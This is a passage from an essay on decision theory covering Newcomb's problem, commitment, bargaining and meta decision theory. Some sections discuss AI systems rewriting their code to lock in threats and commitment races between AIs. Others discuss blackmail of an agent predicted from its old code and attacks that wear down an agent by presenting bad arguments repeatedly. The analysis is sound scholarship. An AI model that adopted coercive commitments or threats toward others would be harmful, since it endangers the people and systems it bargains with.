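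Spohn takes ordinary decision theory for granted and ranks points of view as superior or inferior only for changes in beliefs and desires. If we extend the ranking to changes of decision theory, an open agent can judge a change by how it would come about, without having to score the theory it might end up with. It can treat a conclusion reached through long study, with accurate information and no manipulation, as coming from a superior point of view, and one caused by tampering with its code as coming from an inferior one. People do much the same when they take a course, since they can't know in advance what it will convince them of.

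But the ranking has to be independent of the agent's present decision theory. If a CDT agent ranked its future selves by the effects of becoming them, it would rank an LDT self below Son of CDT whenever someone had already predicted its choice. Newcomb-like problems also cast doubt on rankings that seem safe. In the transparent-box version, an EDT agent that looks inside gains information, which ought to improve its point of view. But before looking, the agent would rather its better-informed self didn't make the choice.

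### How Spohn and Jeffrey changed their minds

Spohn changed sides on Newcomb's problem. In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, he recalls that he was an "ardent two-boxer" from 1976, when he developed his own version of CDT. He accepted the reply that two-boxers can't help it if someone rewards irrationality, until years later it struck him as self-pitying and wrong.

So he doubted two-boxing because of its lack of success, but he didn't abandon CDT. He tried to show that CDT recommends taking one box when the problem is described properly, and he began with a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A scientist offers someone $10,000 if, by midnight, he intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make him feel awful for a few hours. A brain scanner checks his intention, and if he has it, he gets the money whether or not he drinks. By noon the scan will be over and he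 will have no reason to drink, so it seems he can't honestly intend to.

Spohn answers that he can make a real decision before midnight, which includes refusing to reconsider it. The decision then causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Deciding to drink causes a few bad hours but also a $10,000 gain, so CDT recommends it.

Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. The usual causal diagram has a node for the act and another for the prediction, with no arrow from the act to the prediction. Spohn adds a node for the decision, meaning the beliefs, desires and intention that produce the act, and suggests that this decision causes both the act and the prediction. This requires no backward causation. He thinks Newcomb's problem resembles the second of two stories about smoking. In the first, a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, so someone who has the desire may as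 well smoke. In the second, the desire itself causes cancer, so a rational person should not have the desire and therefore should not smoke.

The obvious objection is that someone standing in front of the boxes decides only then, after the prediction has been made. Spohn concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. He suggests that the person may have been committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by reflecting, much as people have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered the question.

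Whether this makes Spohn an example of an open agent depends on whether he is right. If an earlier decision causes the prediction, even a frozen CDT agent could accept his argument, because it corrects the agent's beliefs about the problem without changing its decision theory. If the decision comes too late to cause the prediction, Spohn has in effect changed his decision theory, though he still uses the same name for it.

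Richard Jeffrey, whose 1965 book *The Logic of Decision* is the source of EDT, changed his mind several times, according to Spohn, who cites works from 1983, 1988 and 1996. In the 1983 edition of his book, Jeffrey added a test of "ratifiability", which an act passes if it would still look best to an agent who had finally decided on it. Suppose an agent has decided to take only box B. Omega has probably foreseen this and filled the box, so the agent would now get $1,000 more by taking both. One-boxing fails the test, and two-boxing passes. The test let Jeffrey agree with CDT about the case without bringing causation into his theory. Towards the end of his life, he concluded that Newcomb's problem is not a decision problem.

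Spohn and Jeffrey each adjusted their verdicts, principles and descriptions of the problem until these fitted together. Spohn gave up two-boxing but kept his causal principles. In 1983, Jeffrey gave up one-boxing without bringing causation into his theory. Each could give good reasons, but which way he changed his verdict depended on what he was unwilling to give up.

### Whether open agents would converge

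If conclusions depend on what each agent is unwilling to give up, open agents with different starting views may never agree. Participants in the LessWrong discussion of Tyre's question disagreed about how likely this is. One thought that decision theories are probably more like values than beliefs about the world, and so saw no reason to expect sufficiently intelligent beings to settle on the same one. This participant pointed out, for example, that CDT and EDT agents would rewrite themselves into different kinds of agent.

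A second participant thought this was extremely unlikely to be right, arguing that greater intelligence reliably leads agents to cooperate with copies of themselves. The first agreed about copies, but said that the successors of CDT and EDT agents would still behave differently.

The second participant then compared decision theories with priors, the probabilities an agent starts with before seeing any evidence. Agents with different priors often come to agree as they observe more, but not always. An agent that gives a hypothesis zero probability will never believe it, whatever the evidence. Agents therefore converge only if their priors belong to the same class, and the same may be true of decision theories. The participant guessed that all actual minds would belong to one class, but admitted that nobody had studied the question.

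Research on priors gives some reason for caution. A standard defence of Bayesian reasoning says that, under various conditions, agents who share more and more evidence will almost surely become certain of the truth. In *Deceptive Credences*, Gong, Kadane and colleagues examine ways this can fail, including cases where an agent becomes certain of something false. The philosopher Gordon Belot gives a simple example of evidence that can't settle a question. Someone tosses a coin forever, and we have to work out whether it favours heads or tails by two to one, and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses reveal the bias but not the type of coin.

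An agent that follows causal decision theory and one that follows evidential decision theory can agree on every fact about Omega, the predictor in Newcomb's problem, and still choose differently. Arguments would have to move them toward the same decision theory, as shared evidence moves agents with different priors toward the same beliefs, and nobody has shown that arguments can do this.

The example of CDT and EDT agents building different successors concerns agents that cannot change their decision theory. It shows what each theory recommends, but not what an agent open to persuasion would accept after hearing the arguments. There is little evidence about such agents. Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem since 1969 without reaching agreement. Recent language models nearly all take one box, but they learned from much of the same writing, so their agreement is weak evidence that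 independent reasoners would converge.

The participant who compared decision theories with values also suggested building AI systems that avoid relying on decision theories their users might reject on reflection, and that help people work out which theory they would endorse. The participant had no view on whether this would be easier for decision theories than for values.

### Letting an AI do the philosophy

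Dai would ideally have an AI system solve decision theory for itself by doing good philosophy, rather than by reasoning with the decision theory it already has. Any theory that people devise might contain a flaw that others could exploit, or might make the system bad at negotiating. Dai would therefore rather have a powerful system use its computing power to find and fix such flaws than to act on a particular theory, at least until it concludes through philosophy that it should start acting.

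Yudkowsky rejected proposals of this kind in 2012. He argued that philosophical problems are problems "because we don't know what procedure will output the right answer", not because they need more calculation than a human mind can manage. He thought that anyone who had the procedure could probably find the answer with little computing power. He allowed that a machine might in principle answer a philosophical question that its builders couldn't, but he thought that builders with no idea how to solve the problem could not reliably know that their program would solve it. His example was someone who claims to have written a program that would solve the problem of free will in a thousand years of processor time.

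Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* argues for the opposite view. Dai suggests that philosophy may be a slow but completely general way of solving problems, which people can use even though they can't specify it. He compares it to a theoretical computer, described by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can edit its earlier output. The machine solves a problem if it eventually stops editing and its final output is correct. Even an observer who knows that this will happen may never know whether the current output is final. Similarly, there may be no number of rounds of argument that is always enough to settle a philosophical dispute, whereas a proof can settle a mathematical one.

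If Dai is right, someone could have good reason to trust a procedure without being able to specify it, which Yudkowsky found improbable. But a machine would have to copy the procedure accurately, and Dai explains why that is hard. He divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and updating a hidden mental state that affects how the thinker does both. A machine-learning system might learn from human judgments how to evaluate arguments, then search for the ones it rates most highly. But it would have few examples from which to learn how people propose ideas, and nobody can observe the hidden state. The copy might settle on answers that human philosophers never would, and nobody would have a good way to find out.

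A commenter suggested improving models of philosophical reasoning until they agreed with one another and with careful human thinkers, at least about which answers were not disastrous. Dai replied that all the models might fail on kinds of problems nobody had thought to test. He considered this approach much riskier than first understanding philosophy as well as people understand mathematics, or leaving the work to a group of excellent thinkers in a safe environment with no time pressure.

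Dai and Yudkowsky would therefore both distrust an opaque program that announced the correct decision theory. Yudkowsky wanted people to understand how to solve the problem itself before delegating it, whereas Dai thinks it might be enough to understand how philosophy solves problems. Dai admitted in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* that he was making little progress on this and that almost nobody else was working on it. He also accepted that there might be no correct way to do philosophy, as the critic who recommended building a company had suggested.

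Dai thinks bad philosophy by an AI is a serious risk. He worries more about subtler mistakes than about a system choosing CDT or Son of CDT. For example, an AI might spend too long simulating another agent before bargaining with it. This would give the other agent a reason to commit to accepting only deals in its own favour, because it would know that the simulation would reveal the commitment.

In 2026, the research organisation Forethought interviewed Dai about whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI systems with crucial questions about the long-run future, and whether the systems' wisdom will lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought. Bentham's Bulldog gives a probability of about 60% that people could in principle build AI systems that discover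 the right answers to important moral questions, and expects philosophical progress to be fast because most philosophy requires no experiments, using Newcomb's problem as an example.

One of the post's proposals relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning and train them to improve. The resulting systems would grade the next generation, and so on. The graders would reward competence rather than agreement with their own views, which protects against training a system to flatter its teachers. But if CDT and LDT each have excellent defenders, the process could produce even better defenders of both. The post concedes that something similar might happen with Kantian and utilitarian ethics.

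The other main proposal, from the researcher Carl Shulman, answers Yudkowsky's objection more directly. Developers would build several superintelligent systems that form beliefs in different ways, for instance by giving different weight to simplicity or intuition. They would test these systems on questions with checkable answers in fields such as mathematics and forecasting, then ask the most accurate ones about philosophy. People would have evidence about a method before they knew what answer it would give. This might not help with decision theory, because a CDT agent and an LDT agent can have the same beliefs about everything that anyone can check, so they could get the same score. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that some questions may depend on starting with the right intuitions, which these tests might not reveal.

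### Whether openness would prevent retro blackmail

If an open agent has a standard that leads it to accept the case for LDT, it might escape retro blackmail, where the researcher predicts its behaviour from its original code. Soares and Fallenstein don't discuss an agent that changes its mind in this way, so what follows extends their case.

The argument persuades the agent just before it gets the chance to install the patch that would make it refuse to pay. Let f be the probability that the researcher foresaw this change of mind. If the researcher did, and so also foresaw that the agent would install the patch, there is no virus and the agent loses nothing. If not, the researcher expects payment and deploys the virus, and the patched agent refuses and loses $150 million. Its expected loss, in millions of dollars, is therefore

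with the patch: 150(1 − f)

without the patch: 100

Without the patch, the agent loses $100 million whether or not the researcher foresaw its change of mind, because a researcher who foresaw it would also foresee that the agent would leave itself able to pay. The patch is worth installing if f is greater than one third. At f = 0.9, an agent with the patch loses $15 million on average, which is $85 million less than a frozen or theory-bound CDT agent loses. At f = 0.1, the patch would raise the expected loss to $135 million. An LDT agent that knew this would not install the patch and would pay the $100 million, so it would have gained nothing by changing its mind.

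The researcher's chance of foreseeing the change depends on where the argument comes from. If the agent would work out the argument on its own, the researcher can discover this by running the original code. If the argument comes from a book or a visitor, the researcher also has to predict that the agent will come across it.

Uncertainty about whether the agent will hear the argument and accept it can protect the agent, even if it never hears the argument. This uncertainty would deter the very risk-averse researcher in the story. A researcher who cared only about average profit would gain $100 million from a payment and lose $150 million from a refusal, and so would also hold back if the chance of a refusal were above 40%.

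But the agent must have been open to argument from the start. If a theory-bound CDT agent learns that the researcher has its original code and then considers making itself open to argument, it will reject the change for the same reason it rejects the patch. Spohn's suggestion that a person may discover an earlier commitment doesn't help this agent, because its original code commits it to paying.

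## When it pays to be impossible to persuade

Openness to argument can save a CDT agent from blackmail, but it can also endanger an agent that was already safe. Suppose the researcher with the virus is dealing with an LDT agent, which refuses to pay blackmailers. If nobody can change the agent's mind, the researcher has no reason to use the virus. If the agent is open to argument, the researcher can deploy the virus first and then argue for CDT on the grounds that refusing can't prevent an attack that has already happened, while paying would save at least $50 million. A researcher who cares only about average profit deploys the virus, as before, when payment is more than 60% likely. If the argument has a 70% chance of working, the open agent therefore loses $115 million on average, while an LDT agent that nobody could persuade would lose nothing.

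### The power to bind oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who wants to get it for $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer and won't believe him if he says he will pay no more than $16,000. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than that. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would rather walk away. If the seller can see this and prefers $16,000 to keeping the house, the buyer gets his price.

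The bet works only while nobody can undo it. The third party gets nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet.

An opponent can also undo a commitment by argument, a tactic Schelling called casuistry. If a negotiator has publicly committed to a wage based on "productivity", the other side can show that the word is too ambiguous to tell whether a given offer would break the commitment. Losing this argument leaves the negotiator worse off, even if the argument is sound. Schelling therefore denied that intelligence and skill in debate always help in bargaining. In his example, a man who threatens to stab himself on someone's porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

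Promises need the same firmness. A kidnapper may want to release a prisoner who would gladly promise not to identify him, but neither can make the promise binding.

Schelling relied mostly on experience and examples for evidence. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled seeing his ideas in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. He also admitted that an observer can seldom tell whether someone is using the tactic deliberately.

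None of this requires a fixed decision theory. A CDT agent could make the buyer's bet, because the bet causes the seller to accept a lower price. A fixed decision theory matters more when the agent has no outside way to commit itself, such as a bet, and others have to rely on how it makes decisions.

### The toxin puzzle

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, describes a case of this kind, which Spohn later used to defend taking one box. In Kavka's version, you win $1 million if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. Drinking it would make you painfully ill for a day. The contract rules out outside help, such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink or a hypnotist to implant the intention.

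Most people would happily be ill for a day to get $1 million, but Kavka thinks they could not form the intention to drink, or would find it extremely hard. In his view, an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act itself, and by the afternoon they will have no reason to drink.

An agent that never reconsidered its plans would get the money and be ill for a day, while one free to reconsider would get nothing, because of a choice it would have made after the money arrived.

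Keeping the same decision theory for good doesn't guarantee this kind of firmness. A frozen CDT agent still reconsiders every plan as circumstances change, so it would refuse the toxin and, knowing this at midnight, couldn't intend to drink it. A frozen LDT agent can form the intention, because it recognises that its intention at midnight depends on what its algorithm will choose in the afternoon. An LDT agent that was open to argument could lose this ability. If it expected to meet a persuasive defender of CDT in the morning, it couldn't be confident at midnight that it would drink.

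### Keeping to a plan

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that drinking the toxin is rational. His main example concerns two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Both would do better harvesting together than alone. But the farmer whose crops ripen first is about to sell his farm and move to Florida, so once he has received help, returning it would take work and gain him nothing. His neighbour knows this and can tell whether an assurance is sincere. If the first farmer cares only about the future consequences of each act, he can't sincerely promise to return the help, so both farmers harvest alone.

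Gauthier concludes that the farmer is wrong about which reasons should guide him. We should judge a way of deliberating by everything it does for the agent's aims, including the opportunities it creates. A farmer whose way of deliberating leads him to keep his word gets help with his harvest and does better overall, so keeping his word is rational.

Gauthier also considers the objection that the farmer could have good reason to keep his word when he gives it, and better reason to break it when the time comes. He replies that a farmer who knows this about himself can't give a sincere assurance. An open agent can't give one either if it expects someone to talk it out of its promise before it has to act.

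Such an agent can still be open to argument about some things. On Gauthier's account, it should keep an assurance if it expects to do at least as well by keeping it as it would have done by never giving it. Suppose someone offers $100 for an object worth more than that to him, and then learns that the owner would have taken $50. He should still pay the $100, because he is better off than if he had made no offer. But someone who promised to meet a friend, forgetting that he needed the time to prepare for an important interview, may break the promise if doing so would cause only minor inconvenience.

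Most individual threats fail Gauthier's test, because carrying out a failed threat leaves the agent worse off than if it had never made the threat. A policy of making threats can pass, because a firm that retaliates against every price cut, for example, may lose money on one occasion and still gain from the policy as a whole. But no policy could justify what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring disaster on the agent if it failed, because the disaster would outweigh everything the policy had gained.

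So an agent can make particular promises credibly and still listen to argument about other matters. Its escape clauses have a drawback, however, as another of Gauthier's examples shows. Suppose a farmer who receives help and returns it has an 80% chance of ending up with 8 and a 20% chance of ending up with 0. Without help he gets 5. His neighbour gets 10 if they help each other, 0 if he helps and gets nothing back, and 9 if he doesn't help.

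If the farmer will return the help whatever happens, the neighbour expects 10 and agrees, and the farmer averages 6.4. If the farmer will return it only when he is lucky, the neighbour expects 8 and refuses, and the farmer gets 5. Gauthier's solution is for the farmer to make such promises as part of a policy and accept an occasional loss because the policy benefits him overall.

Even that may bind an agent for too long. Parfit (2001) imagines a man who has made himself ignore threats. This once saved his life, but now he will die unless he hands over a coconut. According to Parfit, Gauthier's view implies that he should keep the coconut and be blown to pieces, because ignoring threats helped him more in the past than it will harm him now.

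### Why it can hurt to know what a rival will do

Thinking longer can also weaken an agent's position before it has promised anything. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The table shows example payoffs, with the agent's payoff listed first.

| | Rival swerves | Rival goes straight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Agent goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

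Let p be the agent's probability that its rival will go straight. Swerving is worth −p, and going straight is worth (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p. The agent should therefore go straight only if p is below 10%.

If the rival throws its steering wheel out of the window and the agent sees this, p rises to 1, so the agent swerves and gets −1 while the rival gets 1. If the agent could not see, and the rival knew that, throwing out the wheel would not influence the agent. Schelling noticed the same advantage in bargaining by post, where being unreachable by message can help a bargainer if the other side knows about it.

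The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents can end up racing to commit themselves first. He considers agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their present options arose. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats when the stakes are high enough. Whichever of two such agents commits first can control what the other does, so both want to commit as early as possible.

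Which agent is "first" depends on what each has learned about the other when it chooses, not on clock time. An agent may give in to a commitment its rival won't make until next year if it can already predict that commitment.

This is why Wei Dai worries about an AI system that simulates another agent for too long. Suppose two agents, A and B, each demand a share of $10, and neither gets anything if the demands add up to more than $10. B can predict how A will decide. If A plans to simulate B, find out its demand and then choose the best response, B can demand $9.99, as the LDT agent did in the ultimatum game, and A will settle for a cent. If A instead stops simulating early and commits to demanding $5, B's best response is to demand $5 too, and A gets $4.99 more.

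An updateless agent has some protection, since it can follow the plan it would have chosen before it learned of B's demand. But Kokotajlo thinks agents would then race to become updateless, which is like making many commitments at once. A real agent can't work out every consequence of what it knows, so it has to decide how long to think about game theory before it commits. The longer it thinks, the more it may learn about what its rivals will do.

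### When early commitments collide

In Chicken, both drivers may throw out their steering wheels before either sees what the other has done, and they then crash and get −10 each. Suppose there is a chance c that the rival has already committed without the agent knowing, and that a driver who hasn't committed always swerves. The agent's expected payoff is then 1 − 11c from committing and −c from waiting, so committing is better only if c is below 10%. If a crash gave each driver −100 instead of −10, committing would be better only if c were below 1%.

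The risk of a collision therefore discourages early commitments. But if every agent avoids committing early for this reason, c falls and committing becomes attractive again.

Commitments can also conflict when both sides are trying to be fair. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each modify themselves to punish bullies severely, but they define bullying differently. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution allots, which is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have received.

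Suppose the two systems have 100 units of a resource to divide, and the first can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each system 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 33 and the second about 67, which is two thirds of each side's maximum. If each demands what it considers fair, 50 for the first and 67 for the second, each regards the other as a bully, and they will fight if they can't change their commitments.

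Kokotajlo thinks such agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but that each one gains by committing early. When he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He was later glad that he hadn't been able to commit himself to anything then.

Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo argues that this may not hold for AI systems, because an AI system could alter its code to commit itself much more firmly than a person can. Schelling had observed that neither people nor nations have any simple, universal way to bind themselves.

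In later discussion, Kokotajlo gave some reasons for optimism, though he still considered the problem one of his main priorities. Bullying works only against victims who give in, and most real agents will probably have acquired some defences against it. If a bully expects many victims to resist, it has less reason to commit to threats. His critic pointed out that some bullies may already have committed themselves to harming anyone who refuses. Such a bully may still do great harm to an agent that never gives in, even though it can't exploit that agent with threats.

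### Decision theory as a theory of commitment

The LessWrong post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* proposes treating this kind of firmness as a separate subject. On this view, decision theory is about which choices are rational, and commitment theory is about how we should bind our future selves to choices that will be irrational when the time comes. Functional decision theory would then no longer be a rival to causal and evidential decision theory.

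The central idea is a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Someone who has made this commitment will refuse to pay a blackmailer who threatened them only because he predicted they would pay. In Parfit's hitchhiker, they will pay the driver who rescued them from the desert, even though they still think it would be rational to keep the money.

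The post also applies the idea to a variant of the Bomb case, in which taking the right box requires hours of cleaning instead of a $100 payment and the predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Committing in advance to the left box carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death, while committing to the right box almost certainly leads to hours of cleaning. The left box is therefore the better commitment unless burning to death is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as the cleaning. An agent that has made the great commitment takes the left box even when it sees the bomb there, and it dies.

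The post claims that the great commitment is good by definition. But a commitment made today can influence only predictions that depend on it, so in retro blackmail a CDT agent has no reason to make the commitment. According to the post, this hardly matters for people, since nobody has been predicting them accurately enough. That is plausible, but less reassuring for a program whose developers have kept its old versions.

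The great commitment is also vague. Under the post's proposal, people make it first and leave its exact content to later research. This leaves room to correct mistakes, but a blackmailer could also use Schelling's casuistry to try to persuade the agent that its commitment doesn't cover the present case. A precise commitment would be harder to argue away, but also harder to correct if it turned out to be wrong.

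In the comments, Dai objected that the proposal gives up on the meaning of "rational". Dai argued that no one had yet ruled out the more elegant view that people should always do what is rational, and so saw no reason to concede that they should force their future selves to be irrational. The author replied that one could treat commitment as a second aspect of rationality, and that it can help to start a conversation with smaller claims. The author also doubted that the framing ultimately works, because justifying the choice of the left box leads back to metaphysics.

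Dai's objection also matters for power, because an agent that considers its own commitment irrational has a reason to listen to anyone who offers it a way out. In the post's version of the Bomb story, the committed agent lunges for the right box and barely stops itself. An agent that considers it rational to keep the commitment is harder to talk out of it, because someone would first have to convince it that its decision theory was wrong.

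### Bad arguments and hostile ones

The post asks its readers to make the great commitment on the count of three, and only afterwards tells them that they have in effect adopted functional decision theory. One reader reported that part of their brain automatically started trying to commit, while another part was screaming that committing without thinking it through would be extremely stupid. The post was friendly and its author apologised for the trick, but a hostile writer could use the same method.

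Even an agent that is good at judging arguments may be vulnerable to an opponent who can keep trying. Suppose the agent rejects each bad argument with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. If an opponent presents 20, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The opponent can also choose which arguments to present and leave out the counterarguments. A frozen agent avoids this danger, at least for its decision theory.

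But an opponent may not need persuasion to exploit a frozen agent. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, the seller takes an average of $0.25 from a CDT buyer each time he buys a box, using only her ability to predict him. If the buyer can't change his theory, she can keep doing this for as long as he has money. A buyer open to argument might eventually be persuaded to buy nothing.

### A break-even calculation

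To compare these dangers, let f be the share of an agent's decisions in which a flaw in its decision theory matters, and L the average loss the flaw causes in those decisions. L excludes losses that the agent could have prevented by modifying itself as its present theory recommends, because a theory-bound agent can prevent those without being open. Let q be the probability that argument leads an open agent to correct the flaw. Openness then gains the agent an average of qfL per decision.

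Let r be the chance per decision that a bad argument misleads the agent, and W the cost when this happens. Openness pays if

q × f × L > r × W

As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose the flaw matters in one decision in 100, so f = 0.01, and costs 100 units of utility each time. If q = 0.8, openness gains 0.8 units per decision. If each bad argument that succeeds costs 20 units, the result depends on r:

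| Chance of being misled, r | Gain from openness | Cost of openness | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Openness loses 0.2 |
| 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Break-even |
| 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Openness gains 0.2 |

Nobody has measured these quantities for a real agent, and the result is sensitive to all of them. If the flaw mattered in only one decision in 1,000, openness would leave the agent better off only if r were below 0.4%. The same threshold would apply if the flaw mattered in one decision in 100 but each bad argument misled the agent for ten decisions, losing it 20 units in each, because W would then be 200.

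The calculation also leaves out what the agent loses by being less credible. At r = 0.03, openness is ahead by 0.2 units per decision, so it would no longer be the better policy if the agent lost more than that in failed bargains and extra threats because it was known to be persuadable. The value of r is also unlikely to stay constant, because opponents will present more bad arguments if they find that such arguments work. Rules about when to consider an argument, and from whom, could reduce r, but rules strict enough to keep out most bad arguments would probably reduce q as well.

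## Acting on several decision theories at once

The agents discussed so far follow one decision theory at a time, even if they can switch to another. An agent could instead spread its confidence over several theories and let each influence its choices. An argument for EDT or LDT would then only have to raise a CDT agent's credence in that theory (the probability the agent gives to it being correct), rather than convert the agent completely.

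In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Nozick proposed scoring each act by a weighted sum of its expected utility according to CDT and its expected utility according to EDT. He had noticed that people's choices depend on how much the boxes hold. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) explains that someone absolutely confident in the case for two boxes would take both even if box A held a single dollar, while someone absolutely confident in the case for one box would leave box A behind even if it held nearly a million. Nozick thought it unreasonable to be that confident in either case. He also wanted to add symbolic utility, the value of an act for what it expresses (*Nozick's Dilemma*, LessWrong).

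Nozick's weights are not probabilities. He held that both theories are legitimate, and that the weights measure how much force each one has. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, uses credences instead. An agent that follows his "meta decision theory" picks the act A with the highest value of

MEV(A) = Σ P(D) × V(A according to D)

Here D ranges over decision theories, P(D) is the agent's credence in D, and V is the expected utility that D assigns to the act. MacAskill objects that Nozick cannot explain why the weights should have particular sizes, whereas credences provide an explanation. Arguments can also change an agent's credences. With fixed weights, Nozick's sum would be another decision theory for a frozen agent to follow.

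### How little credence it takes

Suppose Omega is right 99% of the time. According to EDT, taking only box B is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000. EDT therefore favours one box by $979,000, while CDT favours two by $1,000. An agent with credence c in EDT and 1 − c in CDT takes one box if

979,000c > 1,000(1 − c)

This holds when c is above 1 in 980, or about 0.1%.

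An agent that is 99.95% sure of CDT therefore takes both boxes and averages $11,000. If an argument for EDT lowers its confidence in CDT to 99.8%, it takes one box and averages $990,000, provided Omega foresaw the change. The agent has reversed its choice because of an argument that it thinks is almost certainly wrong.

A small doubt can also lead an agent away from EDT. If box A holds $979,000, EDT favours taking one box by only $1,000 and CDT favours taking both by $979,000, so an agent that is 99.8% sure of EDT takes both. If this is a mistake, it costs the agent only $1,000 on average, since two-boxers now average $989,000 and one-boxers $990,000. By comparison, a small credence in EDT gains a CDT agent an average of $979,000 in the other version of the problem.

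### Whether people already weigh theories

MacAskill defends weighing the theories partly by changing the stakes in familiar cases. In one case, a transparent box holds a stick of gum, and an opaque box holds enough medicine to save a million lives if a reliable predictor expected the agent to leave the gum. Taking the gum as well seems absurd. In another, the transparent box holds medicine for a million lives, and the opaque box may hold the same amount plus a stick of gum. Leaving the transparent box seems absurd. Under EDT the agent should take only the opaque box in both cases, and under CDT the agent should take both boxes in both cases, so neither theory fits both judgments. An agent that weighs the two theories, with a reasonable credence in each, would leave the gum in the first case and take both boxes in the second.

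MacAskill gives the same explanation for the Psychopath Button, a case from the philosopher Andy Egan. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them and is almost certain that he isn't one, but he is also confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Under CDT he should press it, which most people think is a mistake. MacAskill's explanation is that these people give EDT some credence, and under EDT Paul's life is at stake.

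In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) offer some experimental support, reporting that participants in their study were more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher for EDT than for CDT.

But people might respond to stakes simply because they doubt that the predictor works as described, as a commenter suggested on *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem*, the LessWrong post where MacAskill had outlined his idea. Schmidtz and Wright similarly think the controversy depends on whether one believes that the choice can't influence the contents of the box. MacAskill replies that he would still leave the transparent box in the first example if it held medicine for ten thousand people instead of gum. Doubt could still explain that choice. A CDT agent would be risking a million lives to save ten thousand, so by its own calculation it should take only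 the opaque box if it thinks there is more than a 1% chance that its choice controls what that box holds.

The two explanations have different implications when an agent faces both examples at once. CDT recommends taking all four boxes, and EDT recommends taking only the two opaque ones. An agent that gives each theory a credence of 50% leaves the gum and takes the transparent box of medicine. Under each theory, that combination is worse than the best option by only a stick of gum. MacAskill thinks the agent ought to choose it, even though the agent knows that the correct theory, whichever it is, recommends something else.

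### What an argument is worth to the agent

MacAskill and colleagues imagine that a time machine delivers a book from the year 10,000, which explains the correct decision theory so clearly that it convinces every reader. The book costs $5, and the agent will forget its contents after making one decision. If that decision is a Newcomb-like problem with lives at stake, they think it would be reckless not to buy the book. Yet EDT and CDT both imply that the agent should save the $5, though EDT implies taking one box and CDT implies taking two.

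They don't calculate what the book would be worth in the money version of Newcomb's problem, but we can do so from the figures above. An agent with 1% credence in EDT takes one box. It gives a 99% chance to the book supporting CDT, in which case it would switch to taking both boxes and gain $1,000 by CDT's reckoning, so the book is worth up to $990 to it. An agent with 0.05% credence in EDT takes both boxes and would pay up to 0.0005 × $979,000, or about $490, for the book. A theory-bound agent that is certain of CDT would pay nothing. Unlike the theory-bound agent, an agent that weighs theories therefore has a reason to look for arguments about decision theory.

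Their simplest argument for weighing decision theories doesn't rely on a Dutch book. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem box A is empty, and box B works as usual with a 99% accurate predictor. CDT is indifferent between taking only box B and taking both boxes, while EDT favours taking only box B by $980,000. Someone who is 90% sure of CDT loses nothing by CDT's standard if they take only box B, and may gain a lot by EDT's, so it seems clear that they should take only box B.

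### The Evidentialist's Wager

The paper's main argument concerns altruistic agents. Box A now holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and box B holds ten doses or none. With a 99% accurate predictor, EDT favours taking only box B by 8.8 expected lives, and CDT favours taking both boxes by one life. An agent with 1% credence in EDT and 99% in CDT would compare 0.01 × 8.8 with 0.99 × 1 and take both boxes.

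MacAskill and colleagues then add other people, now or in the distant future, who reason somewhat like the agent and face similar choices. According to EDT, if the agent takes one box, that is evidence that they will too, so the lives they would save count in favour of taking one box. According to CDT, those lives make no difference to the agent's choice, because the agent can't affect what the other people do. If the agent's choice raises the probability that each of them takes one box by 1%, 1,025 such people are enough to make the agent take one box. The paper cites an estimate that the Earth could sustain 10¹⁶ future human lives, so MacAskill and colleagues think an altruist should usually act as EDT recommends, even if the altruist is much more confident in CDT. The same argument favours functional decision theory over CDT.

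The wager doesn't change how an agent acts if the agent cares only about its own money. Even for an altruist, whether the wager increases power depends on whether the choices of people the agent can't causally influence count as results of its actions. CDT and EDT disagree about that, and giving weight to both theories determines how the agent will act but not which theory is right.

### Whether the stakes are comparable

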